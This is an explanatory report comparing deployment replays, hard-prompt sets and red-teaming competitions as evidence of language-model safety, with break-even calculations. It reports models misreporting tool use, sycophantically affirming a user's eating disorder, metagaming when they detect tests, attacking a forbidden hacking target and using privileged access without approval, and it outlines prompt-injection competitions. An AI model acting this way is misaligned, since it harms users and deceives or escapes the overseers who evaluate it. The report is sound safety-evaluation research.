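OpenAI has published the most direct comparison of ordinary traffic and selected hard prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested *deployment simulation*, which estimates a new model's failure rates before release by replaying the openings of real past conversations to it. OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, using private conversations that outsiders can't check.

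### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the answers to look for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
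4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions and count the failures. The share of answers that contain a failure is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one answer per conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues also simulated several exchanges, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. Still, every retry in the sample was a reaction to the old model's answers. If users later find a new way to steer the new model, a replay can't include it.

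The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. It would therefore miss illicit requests that people make in temporary chats.

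For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods:

- **Hard prompts:** OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that made earlier models fail, and reports how each new model does on them. The set covers nine of the 20 categories. To turn these scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category through the results of just three earlier models.
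- **No change:** This method assumes that the new model will fail exactly as often as the previous one.

### What the replays predicted

The simplest test was predicting whether a failure would become more or less common with a new model. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 comparisons. Of these, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%).

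Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the scores couldn't be used to predict whether the real rate would rise or fall. Excluding extremism, the replays were right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. The three misses should still count, because a test that every model passes can't reveal a change such as the rise in the real rate of extremist content from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

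When smaller changes are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 comparisons (74%) and the hard prompts in 16 (59%). The replays still did better, but their lead was smaller than the 92% against 54% found when smaller changes were excluded.

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
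|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the GPT-5 releases was off by a factor of 1.5.

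The replays predicted real failure rates more closely than the hard prompts did in six of the nine categories that both covered. In one of them, help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.2 had failed on 7.7% of the hard prompts and GPT-5.4 failed on none. That implied a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4. The replays had predicted 12.0. A good result on a set of old failures may mainly mean that the developer has fixed those particular failures.

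The statistical evidence that the replays predict failures better than the hard prompts is fairly weak. Their overall advantage was just large enough to pass the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues don't count it as confirmed because they corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the results.

### Why assuming no change did as well

Overall, the replays predicted failures no better than assuming that nothing would change. They came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right, so a big miss on a common failure worsens the score a lot. The replays predicted the tripling of misreported tool use almost exactly, but lost that advantage by forecasting that false statements of fact would halve, when they rose.

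The replays had a smaller error than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer would want to use replays for the first group and the old rates for the second, but can't know in advance which group a category will fall into.

The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this about 21 times as often as forecast, whereas a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

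OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these showed no clear advantage over either simpler method. The team then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The new forecasts at first seemed to beat the no-change method on average, but that lead disappeared when the team corrected one of GPT-5.2's rates, which it had copied as 74 instead of 267.7.

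To find out why the forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.4 through the same model. These were messages users had really sent it, so any remaining error had to come from chance or from differences between the replay and the real product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5.

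That is encouraging, because a developer can improve the copy more easily than they can predict what users will type next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports a median error of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. But the company had changed its procedure too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. A good forecast requires a good copy of the present product, but it also has to account for new users and new uses.

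### Rare and unknown failures

Replays, like any other sample, can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurred at that rate across all of ChatGPT's consumer traffic in mid-2025 would have happened about 13,000 times a day.

To estimate rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance afterward, or using methods like the extreme-value forecasts described earlier. Neither approach would help with a failure that depends on a new feature, since the old conversations don't use it.

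Replays can still reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later detected it by running their audit on a simulated release of that model, so the audit could have caught it before the real release. But this is one example of a fairly common failure, and the researchers already knew it was there.

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. From this, Williams and colleagues conclude that no such behaviour occurs in more than about one in 35,000 answers. The rule of three would give a much lower limit of about one in 233,000 for 700,000 answers, but only if the audit detected every case. They assume instead that it detects a new kind of failure once it has appeared at least ten times. But the grader might miss a subtle failure however often it occurred.

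### Old failures are not a red team

The hard prompts in this comparison were a fixed set of old production failures, whereas a red team would have read GPT-5.4's answers and adjusted its next attempt. The study therefore compares two ways of reusing old traffic, and it doesn't show whether ordinary use predicts failures better than a fresh red-teaming campaign.

The comparison also favored the replays, because the goal was to predict average failure rates in ordinary conversations, not what a determined attacker could achieve.

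A fairer test of the strong claim would have a new red team attack each model and then check whether replays had predicted what the team found. OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming, which it says remains necessary for rare failures, and hasn't claimed that replays would predict a new red team's findings.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll's companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (June 2026), had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the final answers in about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. It then compared the failure rates in 19 categories with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

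The WildChat forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rate, and 95% were within a factor of 11. This is surprisingly accurate, given that the conversations were two to three years old. For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested with both sources, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. In 64% of comparisons, it correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often, while guessing would be right about half the time.

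Predictions from WildChat were much worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked most closely to agentic work, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors may account for much of this gap, since the study also reports an average error of only 3.6 across eight categories that include all six. But the weakness is easy to explain, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting.

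Agentic work is hard to replay even with recent data. If a new model could act on live systems during a replay, it could cause the damage that the test was meant to predict. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, then had another model pick the real session from a pair. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and lookups on network services. These were coding sessions by OpenAI staff, so the result may not carry over to customers' work.

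### Agreement with a synthetic test

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 of its prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. They compared the ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to test models for serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight.

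Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 possible pairs, even though one method used mostly short, ordinary requests and the other used long conversations designed to provoke trouble.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. One is that WildChat may measure a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations. If so, a model that handles ordinary requests well would also tend to do well on adversarial tests.

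The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. Both methods would then be measuring the same common failures, and their agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

The models' ages could also explain part of the agreement. Scores on both tests improved over time, so the tests could measure different things and still both rank newer models above older ones. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative, but there are few such comparisons among 11 models.

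The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Using an older model, o3, as the judge reversed only five of the 105 pairs in the full ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether the best model was safe enough, because every model in it might fail under a determined attack.

### When a model recognises a test

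Evidence from real use has one clear advantage over artificial tests, which can make a model look safer than it is. This happens when the model detects that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behaves better than usual.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

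| Measure | Real conversations | Artificial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |

Replayed conversations were close to real ones. The model classified 5.1% of them as tests, and the other two rates were also within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol, its next flagship model, metagamed very little in replayed conversations but much more in some artificial tests, especially impossible coding tasks.

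The model's near-perfect detection of tests relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Recognising a test when asked doesn't mean that the model was thinking about it while answering, or that it would have answered differently. The metagaming results are more worrying than the detection results, because such reasoning seemed to affect the model's behaviour more often in alignment tests than in replays. Another model made that judgement by reading the reasoning, so it doesn't prove that the awareness caused the behaviour.

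This advantage also doesn't apply to every kind of test. OpenAI's hard prompts came from real users, so they may look as natural as any other traffic. A skilled red-teamer can also write like an ordinary customer. Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests seem to have come from people informally testing it or asking for help with school assignments. A model that behaved better whenever it suspected a test might also behave better with some probing users.

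### What one kind of evidence caught and another missed

In April 2025, ordinary use exposed a failure that pre-release testing had missed. An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, much more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says these answers flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

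The update had done well in automated tests. OpenAI had also run an *A/B test*, giving the update to a small number of users while others kept the old version, and the users who got it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update.

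The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the failure would probably have appeared with far fewer. A change in the model's general manner should show up in thousands of conversations, and the A/B test may well have contained plenty of examples. But nobody was measuring sycophancy, and the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI did measure, and had used to train the update, can reward it. The wider release seems to have helped mainly because far more people could notice the failure and complain.

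Some of the public examples also came from users who were testing the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, which it supplied. The example is still alarming, because someone who really had the disorder could have sent the same words.

The GPT-4o case also counts in favour of testers. A few experts talking to the model noticed something that the A/B test with real users had missed. They weren't strictly red-teaming, and their impression was too vague to identify the fault, but OpenAI later said it should have paid closer attention.

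It is harder to document clear cases where red-teaming found a failure that ordinary use had not shown. When testers find a serious failure before release, the developer normally tries to fix it, so nobody learns whether ordinary users would have found it too. Testing a model already in use can come closer to answering this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts. When OpenAI released that model in July, it said the model went beyond users' wishes in coding tasks at a low rate. The hard, selected tasks brought out a tendency that rarely appeared in ordinary work.

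GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, never attacked the forbidden target in the targeted test. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' ordinary coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, a failure the targeted test had not exposed.

The result for Sol doesn't clearly show red-teaming finding a failure first, either. OpenAI designed the test after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so it already knew what kind of failure to look for.

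## Calculating when use is as informative as red-teaming

OpenAI's tests of Sol and Astra suggest that selected tasks and ordinary work can each expose failures that the other misses. A developer with limited time would still like to know how many ordinary conversations without a failure are as informative as one red-teaming campaign that finds nothing. A fairly simple formula gives the number, but it applies only when both kinds of evidence are used to test the same hypothesis.

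### Two hypotheses

Someone who says that an assistant is safe from a certain failure may mean that the failure is rare in use (its natural failure rate is low), or that no capable attacker can cause it. The second claim covers every input that anyone could send, so a single reproducible successful attack refutes it.

A clean deployment record is evidence mainly about the first hypothesis. If nobody sends the peculiar phrase that makes assistant B recommend mixing bleach with vinegar, B's record over a billion conversations will look the same as that of an assistant that never gives this advice.

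Kaur makes the same point about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. A perfect score on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another, because all the failures may come from a kind of input that is rare in the first set but makes up nearly all of the second. Kaur was worried that test results reveal too little about deployment, but the argument applies equally to using results from ordinary traffic to predict how a system will handle an attacker's inputs.

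There may be no amount of ordinary use that is as informative as red-teaming about whether a system can withstand capable attackers. Red-teaming does test this, but an unsuccessful campaign is evidence that the system can withstand them only to the extent that the testers were as skilled, patient and well equipped as the attackers would be.

Both kinds of evidence can help answer some questions. Suppose a developer has retrained a model to stop it giving the bleach advice and wants to know whether the fix worked. If it did, ordinary users and testers should both see the failure less often. Otherwise, users will keep seeing it at the old rate, and testers who could cause it before will probably cause it again.

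### Likelihood ratios and bits

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose testers attack the retrained model and find nothing, a result that is nine times as probable when the fix has worked as when it has failed. A developer who had given the fix an even chance should now put the odds at nine to one in its favour, so the chance that it failed drops from 50% to 10%. A sceptic who had put the odds at nine to one against the fix should now give it an even chance.

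The base-2 logarithm of the ratio measures the evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds, and a ratio of nine gives 3.17 bits. Bits from independent results add, so two results that each have a ratio of nine give 6.34 bits and multiply the odds by 81.

Suppose a failed fix leaves the natural failure rate at *p*, while a successful one halves it. Over *n* independent conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−*np*) if the fix failed and e^(−*np*/2) if it worked. A clean record therefore favors the hypothesis that the fix worked by a likelihood ratio of e^(*np*/2), or about 0.72*np* bits. If the record is just long enough that we would expect one failure at the higher rate (*np* = 1), a clean result provides less than one bit of evidence.

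### Why a clean test says little about rare harms

Kaur applied this reasoning to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and compared finding no failures with finding exactly one. Each row of the table considers whether the model fails at the rate shown or at half that rate.

| Higher rate | Evidence from no failures | Evidence from exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
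| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | 1.00 bits for the higher rate |

As the harm gets rarer, a clean result provides almost no evidence, because a test of this size would nearly always come out clean at either rate. The evidence from one failure approaches one bit. If failures are twice as common under one hypothesis, seeing one doubles the odds of that hypothesis.

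A clean sheet and a single failure among the 520 prompts are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1 in 750. Kaur concludes that a clean sheet is the stronger evidence above that rate, in reply to critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Above about 1 in 375, even a single failure favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually have produced more. At 1 in 100, for example, it would have produced about five. A clean sheet outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the higher rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

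Seeing a model write instructions for a chemical weapon provides one bit of evidence for a given failure rate over half that rate. Most people would instead want to know whether the model can do it at all. On that question, a reproduced failure provides at least 4.3 bits if the testers' procedure produces a false finding 5% of the time. Kaur warns against comparing this figure with the evidence about rates that comes from finding no failures, since the two answer different questions.

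The size of the test also limits what a clean result can establish. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate once the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur recommends that developers admit this for the rarest harms and rely on other evidence. With a billion conversations and perfect detection, mass use lowers the limit to about 1 in 720 million.

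### What it means when testers find nothing

Red-teaming reports often give an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that worked. Kaur shows that to judge how informative an unsuccessful campaign is, we also need to know how often the same campaign would succeed against an acceptably safe model.

If a campaign finds the failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, finding nothing is nine times as probable for a safe model (90%) as for an unsafe one (10%), which gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If the campaign instead found the failure in 85% of safe models, finding nothing would give only 0.58 bits. Five independent campaigns like this would give 2.92 bits, still less than a single campaign with the 10% rate. If the rate were 90% for both safe and unsafe models, finding nothing would give no evidence, even though the attack success rate on unsafe models would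 be unchanged.

These percentages are illustrative. Kaur chose them to show how the calculation works and didn't estimate them from any real campaign.

Measuring these rates is hard. To measure how often they find a failure, testers need a *positive control*, a reference model known to have it. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none publish the result. Measuring how often a campaign wrongly flags a safe model as unsafe is harder still, because someone must first establish that the model is safe. Testers will also overestimate their ability to find the failure if the real model recognises the test and behaves better during it but the reference model doesn't.

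If a tester sends 100 messages, each a reaction to the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. Counting each message as a separate trial would exaggerate the evidence about a hundredfold. A second trial requires someone to start again from scratch, preferably a different tester who doesn't know what the first one tried.

### The break-even volume

The *break-even volume* is the number of ordinary conversations without a failure that provide as much evidence as one red-teaming campaign that finds nothing. To match a likelihood ratio of nine, we set e^(*np*/2) equal to 9, which gives *n* = 2 ln 9 ÷ *p*, or about 4.4/*p*. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, *n* is about 4,400 prompts, the figure that Kaur gives.

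In a deployment record, a failure counts only if somebody notices it. With a detection rate *d*, failures enter the record at a rate of *p* × *d*, so

break-even volume ≈ 4.4 ÷ (*p* × *d*)

The table applies the formula to a service that handles a billion conversations a day.

| Natural failure rate *p* | Conversations needed if all failures are noticed | Time with full detection | Time with 1% detection |
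|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,400 | under 1 second | 38 seconds |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.4 million | 6 minutes | 11 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 44 million | 1 hour | 4.4 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 440 million | 11 hours | 44 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.4 billion | 4.4 days | 440 days |
| 1 in 10 billion | 44 billion | 44 days | 12 years |

For a failure that happens once in a million conversations, mass use becomes more informative than the red-teaming campaign within a day, even if the developer notices only one failure in 100. For a failure that happens once in 10 billion, at the same detection rate, the model would be retired long before mass use became as informative as the campaign. A service with a million conversations a day needs 1,000 times as long in every row.

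The formula's most questionable assumption is that both kinds of evidence test the same pair of hypotheses. It requires the campaign to succeed against 90% of models that fail at rate *p* but only 10% of models that fail at half that rate. Real testers would seldom see such a large difference, since anyone who can break the first model can probably break the second. The campaign then provides much less than 3.17 bits on this question, and less ordinary use is needed to match it. With the weaker campaign's success rates of 90% and 85%, the break-even volume is only about 0.8/(*pd*).

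The choice of the lower rate matters less. Even if a successful fix eliminated the failure from ordinary use, the break-even volume would fall only to 2.2/(*pd*), half the standard figure.

Second, the record may well contain failures. At the break-even volume, we should expect 4.4 detected failures at the higher rate and 2.2 at the lower one, so even if the fix worked, the chance of seeing none is 11%. A record with failures is still informative, because each detected failure subtracts exactly one bit from the evidence for the fix. One failure leaves 2.17 bits in favour of the fix, and four leave 0.83 bits against it.

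If the fix worked, a record of this length provides about one bit on average. The campaign provides about 2.5 bits on average, since it will usually find nothing. A developer who doesn't yet know how either will turn out should therefore use about 11.5/(*pd*) instead of 4.4/(*pd*). For a rate of 1 in a billion with full detection, that means waiting 11.5 days.

Matching one campaign may also not be enough. Kaur derives the required evidence from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. A developer who starts from even odds should then release only if the evidence favours safety by at least 100 to 1, or 6.6 bits. That takes three independent campaigns of the 90% and 10% kind, or a clean record of about 9.2/(*pd*) conversations.

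### What moves the break-even point

Users who probe the system shorten the break-even time more than anything else. In the earlier example, they raised the natural failure rate from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million. That cuts the break-even time about a hundredfold, from 4.4 days to about an hour with full detection, and from 440 days to 4.4 days with 1% detection.

Nearly all of that evidence comes from the probing users, who hold about 44,000 of the 44 million conversations in the first hour or so. The record therefore shows whether people with their skills still cause the failure at the old rate, but not what a better attacker could do.

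The hundredfold gain also depends on the developer noticing the probing users' failures as often as other users'. People who test an assistant for fun may post what they find, but someone who wants the answer for a crime will keep quiet. If the developer noticed 1% of other users' failures but only 0.01% of the probing users', the wait would fall from 440 days to 220, a twofold gain.

Dependence between conversations lengthens the wait and can make it endless. Suppose the service has 500 million users who each hold two conversations a day, and the failure affects only a few of them, in a tenth of their conversations. At an overall rate of 1 in a billion, five users are affected if the fix failed and two or three if it worked. The break-even time with full detection then rises from 4.4 days to 10.

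After that, further use adds little evidence. The same people keep using the system, so the evidence can never exceed about 3.6 bits, however many years pass without a failure. At 1 in 10 billion, the limit is about 0.36 bits, so this group of users could never match the campaign.

False alarms lengthen the wait the most. With the earlier grader, which wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, the developer has to judge whether there are more flags than false alarms alone would produce. If the false-alarm rate *f* is known exactly and is much larger than *p*, getting 3.17 bits on average takes about 17.6*f*/*p*² conversations. The wait grows from six minutes to about 42 hours for a failure rate of 1 in a million, and from 4.4 days to about 4,800 years for a rate of 1 in a billion.

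If people check the flags, the original formula applies again. At a failure rate of 1 in a billion, the 4.4 billion conversations would produce about 440,000 false flags. Checking them at two minutes each would take one person about seven years. A large company could afford that for a few serious failures, though probably not for every failure on its list.

### An older debate about software

Software engineers argued about much the same choice in the 1990s. *Operational testing* runs a program on inputs drawn at random in the proportions real users would send. *Debug testing* uses inputs the tester expects to cause failures. The Cleanroom development method generally left out debug testing and relied on operational testing. Boris Beizer, a critic of Cleanroom, said this led to false confidence. The idea of giving up debug testing also disturbed experienced developers of flight-control software.

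Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared the two approaches mathematically in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, asking which one leaves the program more reliable once the developer has fixed every failure the tests exposed. This is a different question from what a clean result proves, but it also has a break-even point.

If the program has a single problem to find, we multiply the number of tests by the chance that each one triggers the failure, and the method with the larger product is better. Even if one debug test takes as many resources as 1,000 operational tests, it is therefore the better choice if it is more than 1,000 times as likely as one of them to trigger the failure.

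When a program has several faults, the comparison becomes less predictable, because finding more failures doesn't always make the program more reliable. Debug testers may remove many faults that users would rarely have met but leave a common one in place. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". A red team can have the same problem if it reports dozens of exotic jailbreaks while the assistant still gives wrong doses to ordinary patients.

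Which method is better can also change as testing goes on. In one of their examples, a program has 20 problems. One causes a failure in 1 in 1,000 uses, and debug testing is good at finding it. The other 19 each cause a failure in 1 in 10,000 uses, and debug testing hardly ever finds them.

| Number of tests | Remaining failure rate after debug testing | Remaining failure rate after operational testing |
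|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 in 10,000 | 29 in 10,000 |
| 400 | 22.6 in 10,000 | 25.0 in 10,000 |
| 1,318 | 19.3 in 10,000 | 19.3 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 19 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 |

Debug testing does better at first because it soon removes the largest problem. It then runs out of problems it can find, while operational testing slowly works through the rest. The tester can't tell when operational testing becomes the better method, since that depends on problems nobody has found yet. Frankl and colleagues suggest using different methods in different phases, which would support red-teaming before release and studying the deployment record carefully afterwards.

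Their model assumes that every failure is noticed and every fix works, and the first assumption favors operational testing. If only 1% of failures were noticed, operational testing would need 100 times as many tests to do as well. They noted that for very reliable programs, debug testing may be the only practical way to find the remaining problems, but it can't show that none are left. Showing that would take more operational testing than anyone could carry out. A service with a billion conversations a day can now carry out much of that testing, but only on people already using the product.

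Twenty years later, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) measured how much testing a directed search can save. They tested AI agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body on its feet. In a typical case, the body fell once in 110,000 trials from random starting positions. A tester would have needed more than 300,000 random trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than it took to train the agent.

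Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, so Uesato and colleagues used records from training to build a second program that predicted which starting positions were risky. They then drew many positions at random and tried only the one that this program rated riskiest.

| Task | Typical random trials to find a failure | Typical directed trials to find a failure | Random trials to estimate the rate | Directed trials to estimate the rate |
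|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Staying upright | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The last two columns give the number of trials needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Because the directed search tried risky positions unusually often, it used importance sampling to correct its estimate. Angell and colleagues later did the same with harmful answers from language models.

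In the median case, the search needed 3,100 times fewer trials to find a fall, but only 34 times fewer to estimate the failure rate. A demonstration needs only one kind of failure, whereas a good estimate has to cover every kind in the right proportion.

This experiment suggests that a directed search can also reveal how common a failure is, and more efficiently than ordinary use, if the testers know how often each input occurs in real use and earlier versions failed in similar ways. A simpler method, which replayed the starting positions that had caused falls during training, found no failures in one case because the agent had learnt to handle those positions. OpenAI's set of old hard prompts had a similar weakness.

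The search could only choose starting positions that might have come up anyway, so it too tested whether failures are rare in use. A real attacker isn't limited to what ordinary users send.

### Success rates in public competitions

Two public competitions have measured how often human attackers succeed. In both, participants won prizes for making AI agents break their rules in simulated jobs, such as sorting email or shopping. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people in March and April 2025. More than 62,000 of the attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and each of the 22 models broke its rules repeatedly.

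The paper itself gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, because it divides by the number of user sessions instead of the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. They liken this to comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. Comparing the 12.7% with another competition's rate per attempt would be the same mistake.

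*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read during its work, such as an email or a web page. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded (8,648 of 271,588). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for each of the 13 models stayed roughly constant as attempts added up, and none ran out of weaknesses during the competition.

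Even the lowest of these rates is very high compared with ordinary use. One red-teaming attempt with a 0.5% chance of success is as likely to produce a failure as 5 million ordinary conversations are if the failure occurs once in a billion conversations. The $40,000 prize pool comes to about 15 cents per attempt, excluding the cost of running the competition and the participants' unpaid time.

The comparison makes attackers look somewhat more effective than they would be in practice, because Dziemian and colleagues gave participants information a real attacker usually wouldn't have: the agent's whole conversation and the exact harmful action to cause. They describe their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single hidden message, not as the frequency of real attacks. A few skilled participants also influenced the results disproportionately.

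An average rate per attempt also doesn't show how unevenly the successes were distributed. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, so even a large red-teaming competition found no failures in the other 24. If the 12,000 attempts against the model were spread evenly across scenarios, each of those 24 received about 325, and by the rule of three the success rate in any of them could still be nearly 1%.

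Those scenarios also suggest rough real values to replace Kaur's illustrative 90% and 10%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, but the true success rate against it could still be as low as 92%. Suppose a new model is either as weak as Gemini or as strong as Claude, and a similar crowd finds nothing in one scenario. The chance of that result is up to 8% if the model is weak and about 65% if it is strong. Using 8%, the likelihood ratio is about eight, or 3 bits.

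That is surprisingly close to 3.17 bits, but the match is weak evidence. The scenarios weren't independent, Gemini received more attempts than Claude, and a model that people broke in 13 scenarios isn't a good example of a safe one. Those 3 bits also came from a large campaign, in which 130 to 160 people attacked most of the models. A campaign by a handful of testers could provide much less information.

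### A procedure for other numbers

A reader with a particular deployment record and red-teaming report can replace the illustrative values as follows.

1. Write down the two hypotheses. If one of them is that no capable attacker can cause the failure, stop here, because the formula doesn't apply.
2. Choose the higher failure rate *p*, and the fraction *r* of it that would remain if the model were safe. Halving the rate means that *r* is 0.5.
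3. Estimate the chance that the campaign would find the failure in an unsafe model, *u*, and in a safe one, *s*. If nobody has tested the campaign on a model known to have the failure, try several values of *u*.
4. Estimate the detection rate *d* by grading a random sample of conversations, and decide who will check the flags.
5. Calculate the break-even volume, which is ln[(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *u*)] ÷ [*p* × (1 − *r*) × *d*].
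6. Increase the result if many of the conversations come from the same people or repeat the same prompt.
7. Compare it with the number of conversations that the current model has handled and the developer has monitored. Conversations with earlier versions count for less, or for nothing.
8. If the record contains failures, subtract log₂(1/*r*) bits for each one from the evidence of a clean record.

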